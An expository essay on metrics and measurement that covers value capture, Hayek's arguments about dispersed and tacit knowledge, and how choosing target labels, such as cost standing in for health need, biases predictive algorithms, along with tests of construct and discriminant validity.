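A harder case for Nguyen is someone who thinks carefully about a metric and then adopts it unchanged. A runner may decide that she wants to run a faster marathon, and that finish time, the standard measure, is also the best one. Under Nguyen's definition she could count as captured, since she has adopted an outside standard without changing it. Yet nothing seems to have gone wrong, so the harm must come from the likelihood that a metric will fit a person's goals badly, rather than from capture itself.

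Nguyen treats interest and engagement as signs that a value suits someone, but people can also enjoy pursuing a bad goal. The Tech Newsday account of Kirorank's closure quotes an employee who automated prompts unrelated to the job and called it "the most fun I've had at work". By Nguyen's test, this goal suited the employee very well. Nguyen could answer that the fun would not have lasted, or that a value has to suit a person's life as a whole, but either answer would mean that enjoyment alone can't tell us whether a metric has led someone astray.

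Showing that anyone's values have changed is also difficult. Nguyen considers value capture well documented, but most of the evidence is about behavior, and people may be acting for the rewards. Interviews don't resolve this either, because someone affected by application capture will still describe the original values. Many comments on Amazon's closure announcement asked for the leaderboard back, which suggests that people enjoyed it for more than its effect on their careers. But they could want it back without thinking that a high rank was the purpose of their job.

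Cases where the metric carries no reward are more informative. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, and the committee behind it warned loudly that the ranking was a gross simplification. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, found that governments still became intensely concerned with their position, although no money or other concrete benefit depended on it. But a government might want a higher rank only because voters and other governments notice it. The couple with the step counters are a clearer example, because nobody was paying them to walk and they still gave up operas and dinners they could have enjoyed, but they are only one anecdote.

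Frye and Ryan found that law school applicants now barely respond to changes in rank, which also suggests that capture may wear off, or that it was never as complete as the online discussions made it seem. A clearer test would follow the same people after an employer or school stopped publishing a score, to see whether they kept making sacrifices for it.

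## Hayek's argument about what cannot be measured

Gaming, conformity and value capture all start after somebody has produced a number. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about an earlier problem, which is how much of what matters could be included in that number. He made two arguments, nearly thirty years apart, and people who cite him often treat them as one. One is that knowledge is scattered among many people, and no central office can collect all of it. The other is that experts who study a society tend to treat what they can measure as what matters.

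### Knowledge of time and place

In the 1930s and 1940s, economists argued over whether a government could plan an entire economy. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that everyone plans, and that the real dispute was over whether one authority should do it for everybody. He granted that if a planner knew all the available resources, techniques and preferences, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. But he thought no planner could know them, for these reasons:

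1. Using resources well depends partly on particular circumstances, such as a machine standing idle, a surplus stock or a cargo ship sailing half empty.
2. Many separate people know about these circumstances, each of them incompletely, and what they believe is sometimes contradictory.
3. The circumstances keep changing, so the knowledge is useful only to someone who can act on it quickly.
4. Statistics omit it, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details.

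Hayek concluded that a central authority working from statistics cannot take direct account of such circumstances and must leave the decisions that depend on them to the "man on the spot".

The fourth premise is the most relevant to measurement. Suppose a ministry's tables show 500 tonnes of tin in stock. If 300 tonnes are too impure for solder and another 100 are in a frozen port, a factory that needs solder this week can use only 100. The total is correct, but it leaves out the tin's purity and location, which the factory needs to know.

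People on the spot also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supplied it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it or switch to something else, although hardly any of them have heard of the mine. They don't need to know whether supply fell or demand grew. Hayek compared them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

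### When the measurable passes for the important

The second argument comes from *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek's (1974) Nobel Memorial Prize lecture, which blamed economists for the inflation of the time. Governments had relied on the theory that total employment rises with total spending, so keeping spending high enough would secure full employment. Hayek accepted that this was probably the only theory of mass unemployment with strong quantitative support, but still thought it false.

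In his view, unemployment came mainly from a mismatch between the goods people wanted and the industries in which labour and other resources were employed. Imagine a country with 10,000 unemployed shipbuilders and 10,000 vacancies in house-building. Extra public spending might put the shipbuilders back to work, but on Hayek's account only for as long as the money kept flowing, and it would delay their move to other work. No statistician could show how far wages in the two trades were from the levels that would end the mismatch, so economists who wanted figures disregarded this explanation. The general argument runs as follows:

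1. What happens in a society depends on a great many particular facts, including how people are connected with one another.
2. Investigators can measure only some of these facts, and perhaps not the important ones.
3. Investigators who accept only quantitative evidence disregard the rest.

They may therefore prefer a false theory that has figures to a true one that lacks them, and do harm by acting on it.

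The first premise relies on a distinction Hayek took from the scientist Warren Weaver. A gas has *unorganised complexity*. It contains an enormous number of molecules, but statistics about their speeds are enough to predict its pressure. A market has *organised complexity*, meaning its behaviour also depends on how its parts are connected, so averages can't replace facts about each part. Without those facts, a theory can make only what Hayek called pattern predictions, which describe the general character of the result but not its details.

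Hayek's example was a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict who would win. Nobody can find out all this, so the result is unpredictable in practice. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one is being played and what the players are likely to do next. *Algorithms and the Abuse of Reason* (Masala, 2024) retells the example as though even detailed knowledge of the players would allow only general forecasts. Hayek wrote nearly the opposite, which matters for judging what computers might achieve.

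The argument is awkward because it also protects Hayek's own theory of unemployment. He admitted that nobody could test the theory statistically, although he named one observation that would count against it: a general rise in wages, with a constant money supply, that did not cause unemployment. A lack of figures neither refutes nor supports a theory. Statisticians can also now count vacancies and jobseekers by occupation, which measures at least part of the mismatch he had in mind.

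An organization can satisfy the first argument without satisfying the second. For example, a school district might let every head teacher control the budget, but the heads might then judge their own schools by test scores alone.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Hayek's 1945 examples mostly involve knowledge that is easy to put into words. A shipper who knows that a steamer is leaving half empty could say so in a telegram. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi drew attention to knowledge that its holder can't fully express. *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2020) quotes his best-known remark, "we can know more than we can tell". *The Costs of Accountability* (The American Interest, 2015) gives a similar example from the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, in which a cook can read "beat an egg" in a cookbook but can learn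 how only through practice.

Festré and Østbye (2024), in *The tacit dimension and behavioural public policy*, explain Polanyi's idea of tacit knowing with the example of recognising a face. People notice the eyes, nose and mouth only as parts of the whole face they recognise. Polanyi saw tacit knowing as something a person does rather than a stock of facts, and he held that even general scientific knowledge could not exist without it. In his later writings, by contrast, Hayek can be read as treating tacit knowledge as one kind of knowledge among others.

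Dispersed knowledge and tacit knowledge are hard to measure for different reasons. A head office could in principle collect dispersed knowledge by asking enough people quickly enough. Asking helps much less when the knowledge is tacit. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to say why. The hospital can usefully record that she is worried, but it can't record what her worry is based on, so it can't easily check her judgment or teach it to a new nurse.

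### The omission comes before the optimisation

Goodhart's law applies once someone uses a measure for control, but the omission Hayek described exists as soon as someone writes the measure down. The ministry's table leaves out the frozen port even if nobody's pay depends on the table, so removing every incentive to game it would not restore the missing detail.

The two problems can combine, because people under pressure to raise a measure can give up whatever it leaves out. Suppose a teacher divides ten hours a week between mathematics, which the school tests, and teaching pupils to work together, which it doesn't. The benefit of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours do the most good, and the school values both equally. Spending five hours on each gives a benefit of 2.24 from each, or 4.47 in total. The school then rewards only test results, and the teacher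 moves all ten hours to mathematics. The benefit from mathematics rises by 41 per cent, to 3.16, but the total falls by 29 per cent because pupils no longer get any benefit from learning to work together.

The test was accurate throughout and nobody cheated. The school lost something it had never recorded, so its records show only the gain.

The survival rate of a surgeon's patients doesn't reflect how ill they were before surgery unless someone adjusts it. The American Interest quotes a review of programmes that published such results for heart disease. The review found little evidence that publication improved care more than measurement alone did, but it found that doctors avoided high-risk patients. This suggests that the omission did little damage until doctors had a reason to exploit it.

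The essay in The American Interest argues that managers who rely on performance figures improve short-term results by using up assets their firm doesn't count, such as its reputation and its employees' loyalty and trust. This is plausible, but it is hard to show how much a firm has lost if nobody can count these assets.

### Muller's use of Hayek

The historian Jerry Muller wrote that essay and later expanded its argument into a book, *The Tyranny of Metrics*. In the book, he writes that a fixation on quantifiable goals "replicates many of the intrinsic faults of the Soviet system". Soviet planners gave each factory an output target, and managers met it by making shoddy goods. Muller thinks schools do much the same when they graduate pupils with minimal skills, as do police forces when they record serious thefts as petty ones.

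He also takes from Hayek the idea that competition helps people discover things nobody knew. In The American Interest, he argues that an organisation that fixes a short list of measurable goals in advance discourages its staff from finding new ones. Callahan's review of *The Tyranny of Metrics* quotes his example of the intelligence agents who located Osama bin Laden. They worked for years, and their measured productivity would have been zero until they found him. Ed Burns, a former Baltimore detective, faced a similar problem when he wanted to build cases against leading drug dealers. His superiors preferred to arrest five teenagers a day on street corners, because every arrest counted the same.

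The Soviet comparison mixes the two problems. Factories made shoddy goods in response to a target, just as police produced the false clearance rates that Campbell described. Hayek's argument instead explains why the planners couldn't simply write a better target, which would have required knowing what every factory's customers needed. Many of Muller's cases don't depend on Hayek's argument. A police officer who records a serious theft as a petty one knows what happened, and the department could find out by checking.

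Muller thinks a doctor who meets a rare disorder should rely on standard criteria drawn from many cases, because no single doctor sees enough of them. This limits Hayek's first argument, since the person on the spot sometimes knows less than the statistics show. For ordinary work, Muller wants teachers, nurses and police officers to help design the measures, because they have tacit knowledge that a distant official lacks.

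A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Muller overlooks the difference between markets and governments. A barber's profit depends on pleasing his customers, so it is a meaningful measure of his success even if he tracks nothing else. Taxpayers can't take their money elsewhere, and they need some way to find out what a school or an army achieves with it. The reviewer therefore wants more measurement of government, but agrees that the measures governments devise are especially inefficient.

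The point about taxpayers exposes a gap in the case against targets, because "trust the professionals" is a poor answer to people who have reason not to trust them. But taxpayers' need for a number doesn't make the available one informative. Education Next's *School Accountability and the Infinite Information Problem* takes a more moderate position. It accepts that state accountability systems can do schools a lot of good, but argues that governments can use only a little of the information relevant to school quality.

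### Prices leave things out too

Hayek criticised statistics for discarding detail, but he praised prices for doing the same. A price puts tin, labour and land on one scale, which is commensuration in Espeland and Sauder's sense, and it doesn't show why tin has become scarce. His objection to statistics therefore can't be that numbers simplify.

Prices and official targets differ in how people produce them and what they do with them. A factory owner who sees a higher price for tin combines it with what he knows about his own machines and decides how much tin to save. An official target often replaces that decision. The price also reflects choices that buyers and sellers made with their own money, using knowledge that none of them had to report. This is a good defence of prices as signals, but it applies to any summary that leaves the decision to the person who receives it. A hospital uses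 infection rates in much the same way when it sends them to the wards and lets the staff work out what to do.

Prices also omit important things. The price of tin may not include the damage a mine does to a river, and someone too poor to buy medicine has no effect on its price, however much they need it. In *On the wisdom of algorithmic markets*, Thornton and Danaher cite economists who argue that speculation and people copying one another can distort prices without any government interference. American Compass points to a 1980 theoretical challenge by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. They reasoned that if prices already revealed everything traders knew, nobody would gain by paying to find out more, so prices can't be fully informative when information is costly.

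A price can also become a target. Muller's essay describes chief executives who held stock options and raised short-term profits in ways that hurt long-term growth. The Cato Institute review acknowledges this danger but argues that share prices still tend to reflect a firm's long-term value, because investors gain by buying underpriced shares.

Someone can therefore accept Hayek's criticism of measurement without accepting his case for markets. The case for markets also requires that prices handle dispersed knowledge better than any alternative, which may be true of tin but not of nursing. A town could leave decisions to ward staff, head teachers or an elected council, who all have local knowledge, without putting a price on anything. Thornton and Danaher similarly separate the two and turn the argument against private companies. Callahan says the wider criticism of replacing experience with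 technique belongs to neither the right nor the left. The anthropologist James Scott, who used related ideas against grand state projects, describes his leanings as anarchist.

### Whether machine learning answers Hayek

Hayek thought that planning failed because the facts were hard to find out, not because the calculations were too hard. In his 1974 lecture, he praised algebra for describing the general pattern of a market even when nobody knows the numbers, and he said that modern computers should make it easy to derive predictions once someone had supplied the facts. Caton (2025) goes further in *Hayek and the Machines*, arguing that Hayek's own theory of the mind was computational, so simulating an economy as many interacting programs is a natural extension of his work. Caton also warns against reducing human decisions to the structure of AI models.

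Faster computers alone therefore do not answer Hayek. The Polish economist Oskar Lange missed this in the 1960s when, as Masala recounts, he suggested using a computer to solve the equations of the economy in less than a second. Better records are a more serious reply because they bear directly on the facts. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, said in 2016 that data would work like an X-ray machine for the world economy and make planning possible. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue in *The People's Republic of Walmart* that large companies already plan on a huge scale.

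This reply is partly right. A retailer's database can record the place, time and condition of every item separately, whereas Hayek thought that statistics had to lump unlike things together. The ministry in the tin example could now list every ingot. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, observe that machine learning discards much less information than older methods of classification. Netflix, for instance, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities".

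Machine learning can also capture some tacit knowledge. Polanyi's remark was about what people can tell, but a program that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to tell it the rule. Software trained on photographs now routinely recognizes faces, the skill used to explain his idea. Farrell and Fourcade give another example, imitating a musician's style, though they find the results sometimes "spookily right" and sometimes misguided.

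Fernández-Villaverde, an economist who uses machine learning in his own research, gives three reasons why it still can't replace markets or policymakers. One is a shortage of data. He wrote in 2020 that a complex neural network needs about 10 million labelled examples, whereas reliable quarterly figures for the American economy gave only 292 observations between 1947 and 2019. The 10 million figure is now badly out of date, since models trained on large amounts of unlabelled material can learn many new tasks from a few examples. But quarterly data will remain scarce, because only about 120 more quarters will have passed by 2050, and the economy will have changed in the meantime.

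His next reason is the Lucas critique, which he illustrates with airline tickets. An airline can learn from its records how much more its passengers will pay for business class. If it then changes the rules for free upgrades, some passengers will gamble on an upgrade instead of paying, and it can't tell from the old records how many. The airline could experiment, as companies often do, but a central bank can't set interest rates at random to see what happens.

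The third reason, which he considers the hardest to overcome, is incentives. His university department has about 32 teachers, and finding the best timetable from their stated preferences takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet. But a professor who wouldn't much mind teaching a large new course has no reason to say so, since the extra work brings no extra pay. If the department asked teachers to name a price for each course, they would exaggerate. Companies can watch what people do instead of asking them, but people may then change their behavior, as the Kenyans in the phone experiment did.

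This is a strong argument against any planner whose interests differ from those of the people who hold the information, but it is less clearly an argument for markets. Fernández-Villaverde admits that his department is too small to support a meaningful market in teaching, so it has to manage with a flawed timetable.

Some knowledge doesn't exist until people need it. A 2025 Conversable Economist post on Hayek's Nobel lecture points out that firms don't know how much tin they could save until a shortage forces them to try. Masala makes the same argument about competition, which Hayek described as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. A complete record of the past would not contain such facts, although a model could reasonably estimate them from earlier shortages.

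Masala's other arguments are weaker. He says that algorithms give only a static view of data, but many now update continuously. He also says that machines can't discover anything new because they can't feel wonder. The argument about missing knowledge doesn't depend on this claim, since even a machine that invented excellent products would have to offer them to people to find out whether anyone wanted them.

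The success of large companies such as Walmart doesn't show that planning could work without market prices, because Walmart plans its deliveries in an economy where it can see what suppliers charge and what rival shops sell for. Thornton and Danaher add that the prices set by algorithms on platforms such as Uber are not the kind Hayek praised. Companies often defend these systems in Hayek's terms, but the platform sets the price and controls what drivers and passengers can see, which makes it more like a central planner.

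Machine learning has therefore weakened the 1945 argument for local facts that leave a record and for skills that a program can copy from examples. It still applies to facts that leave no trace, that people have reason to hide, or that nobody has yet discovered. The 1974 argument is largely unaffected and may even have become more important, because an analyst with a billion records can more easily believe that nothing important is missing. Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, notes that false correlations multiply as data grows, and that a pattern's meaning still depends on the context in which people produced the data.

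### Algorithms, bureaucracies and markets

Hayek compared two ways of organising an economy, and Farrell and Fourcade argue that machine learning resembles both. It sorts people into categories so that an organisation can act on them, as a bureaucracy does, and it keeps adjusting without anyone giving an order, as a market does. The table shows their comparison alongside Hayek's account of prices.

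| | Bureaucracy | Market | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reduces a case to | A broad, standard category | A price | A narrow category or score that can change |
| How it adjusts | Officials revise categories, sometimes after protest | Prices move as people buy and sell | The system reclassifies people by how they react |
| What the people affected can see | Usually the category | The price | Often neither the category nor the reason |

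Farrell and Fourcade consider the last row the most politically important. Until the 1970s, some American lenders openly refused credit to people in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods, and anyone who looked at a map could see the pattern. Credit scores replaced this practice with an individual number that was harder to contest. Some lenders now use weak signals such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone, which makes it even harder for people in the same position to find one another and object together.

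This matters for Hayek's argument because correcting a classification also depends on local knowledge. A borrower knows facts about her circumstances that would show a classification is wrong, but she can't supply them if she doesn't know the classification exists. Farrell and Fourcade acknowledge that bureaucracies often ignored complaints about classifications, so the older system was more visible but not necessarily more responsive.

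A market price moves as many people pursue different ends, whereas a platform's algorithm is constantly adjusted to optimise a quantity its owner chose. Social media companies maximise engagement so that people keep seeing advertisements, while Amazon focuses more on sales. More detailed records would help either company reach its aim, but would not show whether it had chosen the right one.

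## Choosing what a system predicts

A bank that wants to lend to creditworthy people may train a model to predict missed payments, because it has records of those but not of creditworthiness itself. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is its *target variable*, and the value of that outcome in each past case is the *label*. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) uses a similar example to explain *problem formulation*, which means turning a practical problem into a prediction task. Problem formulation also includes choosing the model's inputs and the people it will cover.

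### From an aim to a label

Designers turn an aim into a label by deciding, in turn, which quality would serve the aim, which recorded outcome can represent that quality, and how to code the outcome for training. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe this process at a company they call CarCorp, after one of them had spent six months on its parent company's data science team. CarCorp collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car and sells those details to dealers as leads.

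| Step | What CarCorp chose | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep dealers as customers by sending them better leads | The project manager |
| Construct | Lead quality, meaning how likely a dealer was to finance the person | Business staff and data scientists together |
| Recorded outcome | Dealers' decisions at first, then credit scores | Data scientists ruled out the first, and business staff suggested the second |
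| Label | A credit score above or below 500 | Business analysts |

The later choices all had practical reasons. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the data scientists could not train a model on dealers' decisions. Credit scores weighed heavily in those decisions, but CarCorp could not legally get exact scores without each person's consent. It had approximate score ranges for about a tenth of its leads, but these came from different suppliers and overlapped. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the analysts classified people only by whether they scored above 500. The resulting model did little better than chance on people near the threshold, and the company eventually halted the project.

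These choices also affected who might get a loan. The original plan was to match each person with the dealer most likely to finance them, which would have given most people some chance but repeated the dealers' past preferences. The final version would have discarded everyone below 500, even if dealers had financed such people before, although it might also have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas think neither version is obviously fairer. The staff never debated which was fairer, and the available data largely determined their choice. This was one failed project, but Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several others at the company.

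### Checking a measure against its construct

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that people who build algorithms should borrow methods from social scientists, who have long had to ask whether a number measures what they think it does. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is always a matter of degree and takes several kinds of evidence to support.

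*Discriminant validity* is the part of construct validity that concerns what a measure should not capture. A depression questionnaire has poor discriminant validity if it mostly picks up anxiety. Some overlap is legitimate because the two conditions often occur together, but the questionnaire's scores should not correlate with anxiety more strongly than that would explain.

Comparing a measure with others of the same construct can also help, unless they share a flaw. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. It would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, but all of them miss crimes that lead to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people.

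Jacobs and Wallach also recommend checking whether a measure predicts things that should be related to the construct but that its designers did not build into it. This check differs from testing a model's accuracy on new cases. Researchers used it to discover a serious error in a widely used health-care algorithm.

### When cost stood in for need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year.

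The health systems wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and assumed these were the patients with the greatest need for care. The software's manufacturer used cost to represent need. The model used a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs from one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. They also had the patients' insurance claims and medical records, so they could compare the scores with both spending and health.

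The model predicted spending well for both groups. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

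Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending ranked them below White patients who were just as sick. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as discrimination and distrust of doctors.

To estimate this gap's effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Only about 12 per cent of all the patients were Black, so a hospital that compared only the shares would have found Black patients over-represented in the actual programme and might have seen no problem.

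A better label alone would not produce the simulation's 46.5 per cent, because the simulation used health records from the year a model would have to forecast. Obermeyer and colleagues tested labels separately by training three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
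|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a label that combined health and cost, this excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

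### Why better accuracy did not reveal the error

The manufacturer could have kept improving its model for years without discovering any of this. Developers test a model on held-back cases that have the same kind of label as the training data, so if the label is cost, the test measures only how well the model predicts cost. Passi and Barocas similarly point out that when labels are wrong in both the training and the test data, developers have no way to know when the model is making mistakes.

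Predicting a proxy more accurately can make decisions worse. Suppose two groups of patients are equally sick, but one group's care costs $10,000 a year and the other's costs $8,000, because its members find it harder to see a doctor. A crude model that can't tell the groups apart predicts $9,000 for everyone. Each prediction is wrong by $1,000, but the model ranks the patients equally, as it should. A better model uses postcodes to tell the groups apart and predicts both costs exactly, so it ranks everyone in the second group below everyone in the first. When a label is biased, the choice of inputs therefore matters too. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* investigates this question with the same health-care case.

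Training on cost C brings the model's predictions closer to E[C | X], the expected cost for a patient with inputs X, but the hospital wants to rank patients by E[N | X], their expected need. The test error measures the distance between the predictions and C, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts N.

UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum developed the model, thanked the researchers for their "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. This was accurate but didn't answer the criticism. Independent comparisons would not have helped a buyer much either. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, and also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

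*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would also have passed a conventional check of construct validity, since cost reliably measures how much care people use. That is true if the model is supposed to measure use of care, but if it is supposed to measure need, Jacobs and Wallach's checks would have revealed the problem, because they include comparing the scores with patients' health. Such a check works only if someone has said what the model is supposed to measure and has other data about it.

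### A statistical test for the wrong target

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns discriminant validity into a formal test. The test asks whether a model predicts an *impermissible* outcome, such as race, as well as it predicts *permissible* proxies for what its designers want. It presumes that the model has this fault, and the model passes only if the data give strong evidence against it. With several permissible proxies, the test works as follows:

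1. The analyst chooses the permissible proxies and the impermissible outcome, all of them yes-or-no variables.
2. For each outcome, the analyst uses held-out data to convert the model's scores into probabilities of that outcome. This shows how much the scores reveal about race, for example, even if the designers built them to predict grades.
3. For each person, the analyst calculates how wrong each probability was and ranks the outcomes from best predicted to worst.
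4. The analyst averages the impermissible outcome's rank over everyone, then repeatedly shuffles each person's errors among the outcomes and recalculates the average. If shuffling rarely produces an average rank as bad as the real one, the model passes.

Passing the test is evidence that the model predicts the permissible proxies better, but failing it is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

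Coston tried the test on American law school records. A simple model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether students' first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted less accurately than all three proxies for 45.7 per cent of students. It failed for race, which was predicted more accurately than all three for 91 per cent of them. A second version, which Coston trained with a method designed to remove information about race, also failed for race.

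The failures on race are weaker evidence than they look, because 93 per cent of the students were white. If a score were useless for predicting race, the second step would give every student a 93 per cent probability of being white. Log loss penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, so the penalty for each white student would be only 0.07. For an outcome that divides students in half, such as above-median grades, a useless score has a penalty of 0.69. Race would therefore seem better predicted than grades for 93 per cent of students. The conversion to probabilities does not remove this distortion, although Coston presents it as a way to keep differences in base rates from distorting the comparison.

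Another of Coston's figures gives better grounds for concern than the second version's failure, which could be due entirely to the make-up of the sample. This figure doesn't depend on the racial mix. The original model scores a randomly chosen white student higher than a randomly chosen non-white student about 89 per cent of the time, but it scores a student with above-median first-year grades higher than one with below-median grades only 63 per cent of the time. Part of this difference may arise because first-year grades are hard to predict from anything.

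Coston also tested COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. The scores clearly failed when the impermissible outcome was being under 25, and narrowly failed when it was race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston warns that even a pass would not show that re-arrest is a good proxy for crime.

For the same reason, the test might well have missed the error in the health-care model if the analyst had accepted cost as a permissible proxy. The average score was at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for White patients, so testing the scores against race would have shown little association.

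### Whether a label is easier to change than a habit

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases are fixable. The manufacturer kept its data, inputs and training method and changed only the label. Changing how thousands of doctors judge their patients would be much harder. UnitedHealth had said that doctors' knowledge mattered more than the score, and doctors at the hospital reviewed patients above the 55th percentile before deciding whom to enrol. Of the enrolled patients, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent.

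A label is easy to replace only if someone has recorded a better one. The hospital had diagnoses and blood tests, but CarCorp had few records of dealers' decisions, and nobody has a complete record of crimes. Even diagnoses can miss illnesses in people who have trouble seeing a doctor, so a model trained on diagnoses could still underestimate those people's needs.

Somebody also has to be able to inspect the label. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee that auditors can check a model without seeing inside it by comparing its predictions with outcomes in independent data. This protects trade secrets, but auditors still need both the predictions and the medical records, which few outsiders can get.

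Finally, the people who own or buy the model have to act. In 2019 New York's regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) reported in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that they had found biased algorithms throughout the health-care system while working with dozens of organisations. Obermeyer testified in 2024 that many of the biased algorithms from the original research were still in use, and that many developers still described cost predictions as predictions of "health needs". He gave no count, and he co-founded a company that evaluates medical algorithms, but he has also worked with regulators on the problem. At the same committee's hearing, Senator Wyden (2024) blamed the original failure on a lack of oversight.

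Buyers are often poorly placed to monitor the systems they buy. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that many public bodies lack the data or staff to build their own models. They buy from vendors, whose performance reports often describe a different population or task from the buyer's.

Even with good records and a willing owner, people have to agree on what the programme is for. Care management is partly meant to save money, and predicting total cost identifies the most expensive patients. But the programmes mainly prevent emergencies and increase some other costs, so an insurer interested only in savings might do better to predict avoidable cost. A doctor who wants to reach the sickest patients would predict chronic conditions instead, and comparing accuracy cannot settle which of them is right.

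## The aims that predictive accuracy leaves unstated

Even if the insurer and the doctor agreed to predict chronic conditions, they would still have to decide whether patients could find out why the model had passed them over, and how many healthy people to enrol to reach one sick person. Measuring the model's accuracy answers neither question. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that institutions neglect such questions because an accurate prediction seems to make them unnecessary.

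"Against Predictive Optimization" defines *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. A college that predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions meets this definition. Some other admissions algorithms don't, such as admitting everyone above a fixed test score, which needs no machine learning. A model trained to imitate admissions officers copies past judgements instead of forecasting outcomes, and an algorithm that ranks whole high schools doesn't make decisions about individuals.

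Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 likely examples. They chose eight that were still in use, had serious consequences, and had enough documentation to study:

- COMPAS, for decisions about releasing defendants before trial
- the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, for investigating possible child abuse
- HireVue, for hiring
- EAB Navigate, for finding students who may drop out
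- Upstart, for loans
- Facebook's suicide prediction system
- Optum's ImpactPro, the health-care model that predicted cost
- Velogica, for life insurance

### Seven shortcomings

They then tested each system against seven objections, which they think redesign cannot easily remove.

| Shortcoming | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction versus intervention | A correct prediction does not show what would help | A student may be likely to leave because she is moving to another city, so tutoring won't keep her |
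| Mismatch between target and construct | The model predicts only what someone recorded | Sales figures stand in for job performance but leave out how someone treats colleagues |
| Distribution shift | The people scored differ from those in the training data | Some courts use a risk score where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, and detain too many people |
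| Limits to prediction | Many events in people's lives are hard to foresee | A formula with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
| Unequal performance | Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS's false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants |
| Lack of contestability | People cannot see or correct the reasons for a decision | Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
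| Strategic behaviour | People adapt to the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after theirs |

Technical repairs can't remove every difference in error rates, as a simple example shows. Suppose that in both group A and group B, 60 per cent of people with a high-risk rating reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those with a low-risk rating. Half of group A and a quarter of group B have a high rating. Of every 100 people in group A, 60 will not reoffend, and 20 of those 60 have a high rating. In group B, 70 will not reoffend, and 10 of them have a high rating. A given rating implies the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to have a high rating in group A as in group B. Someone has to decide whether it matters more for a rating to imply the same risk in both groups or for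 the error rates to be equal.

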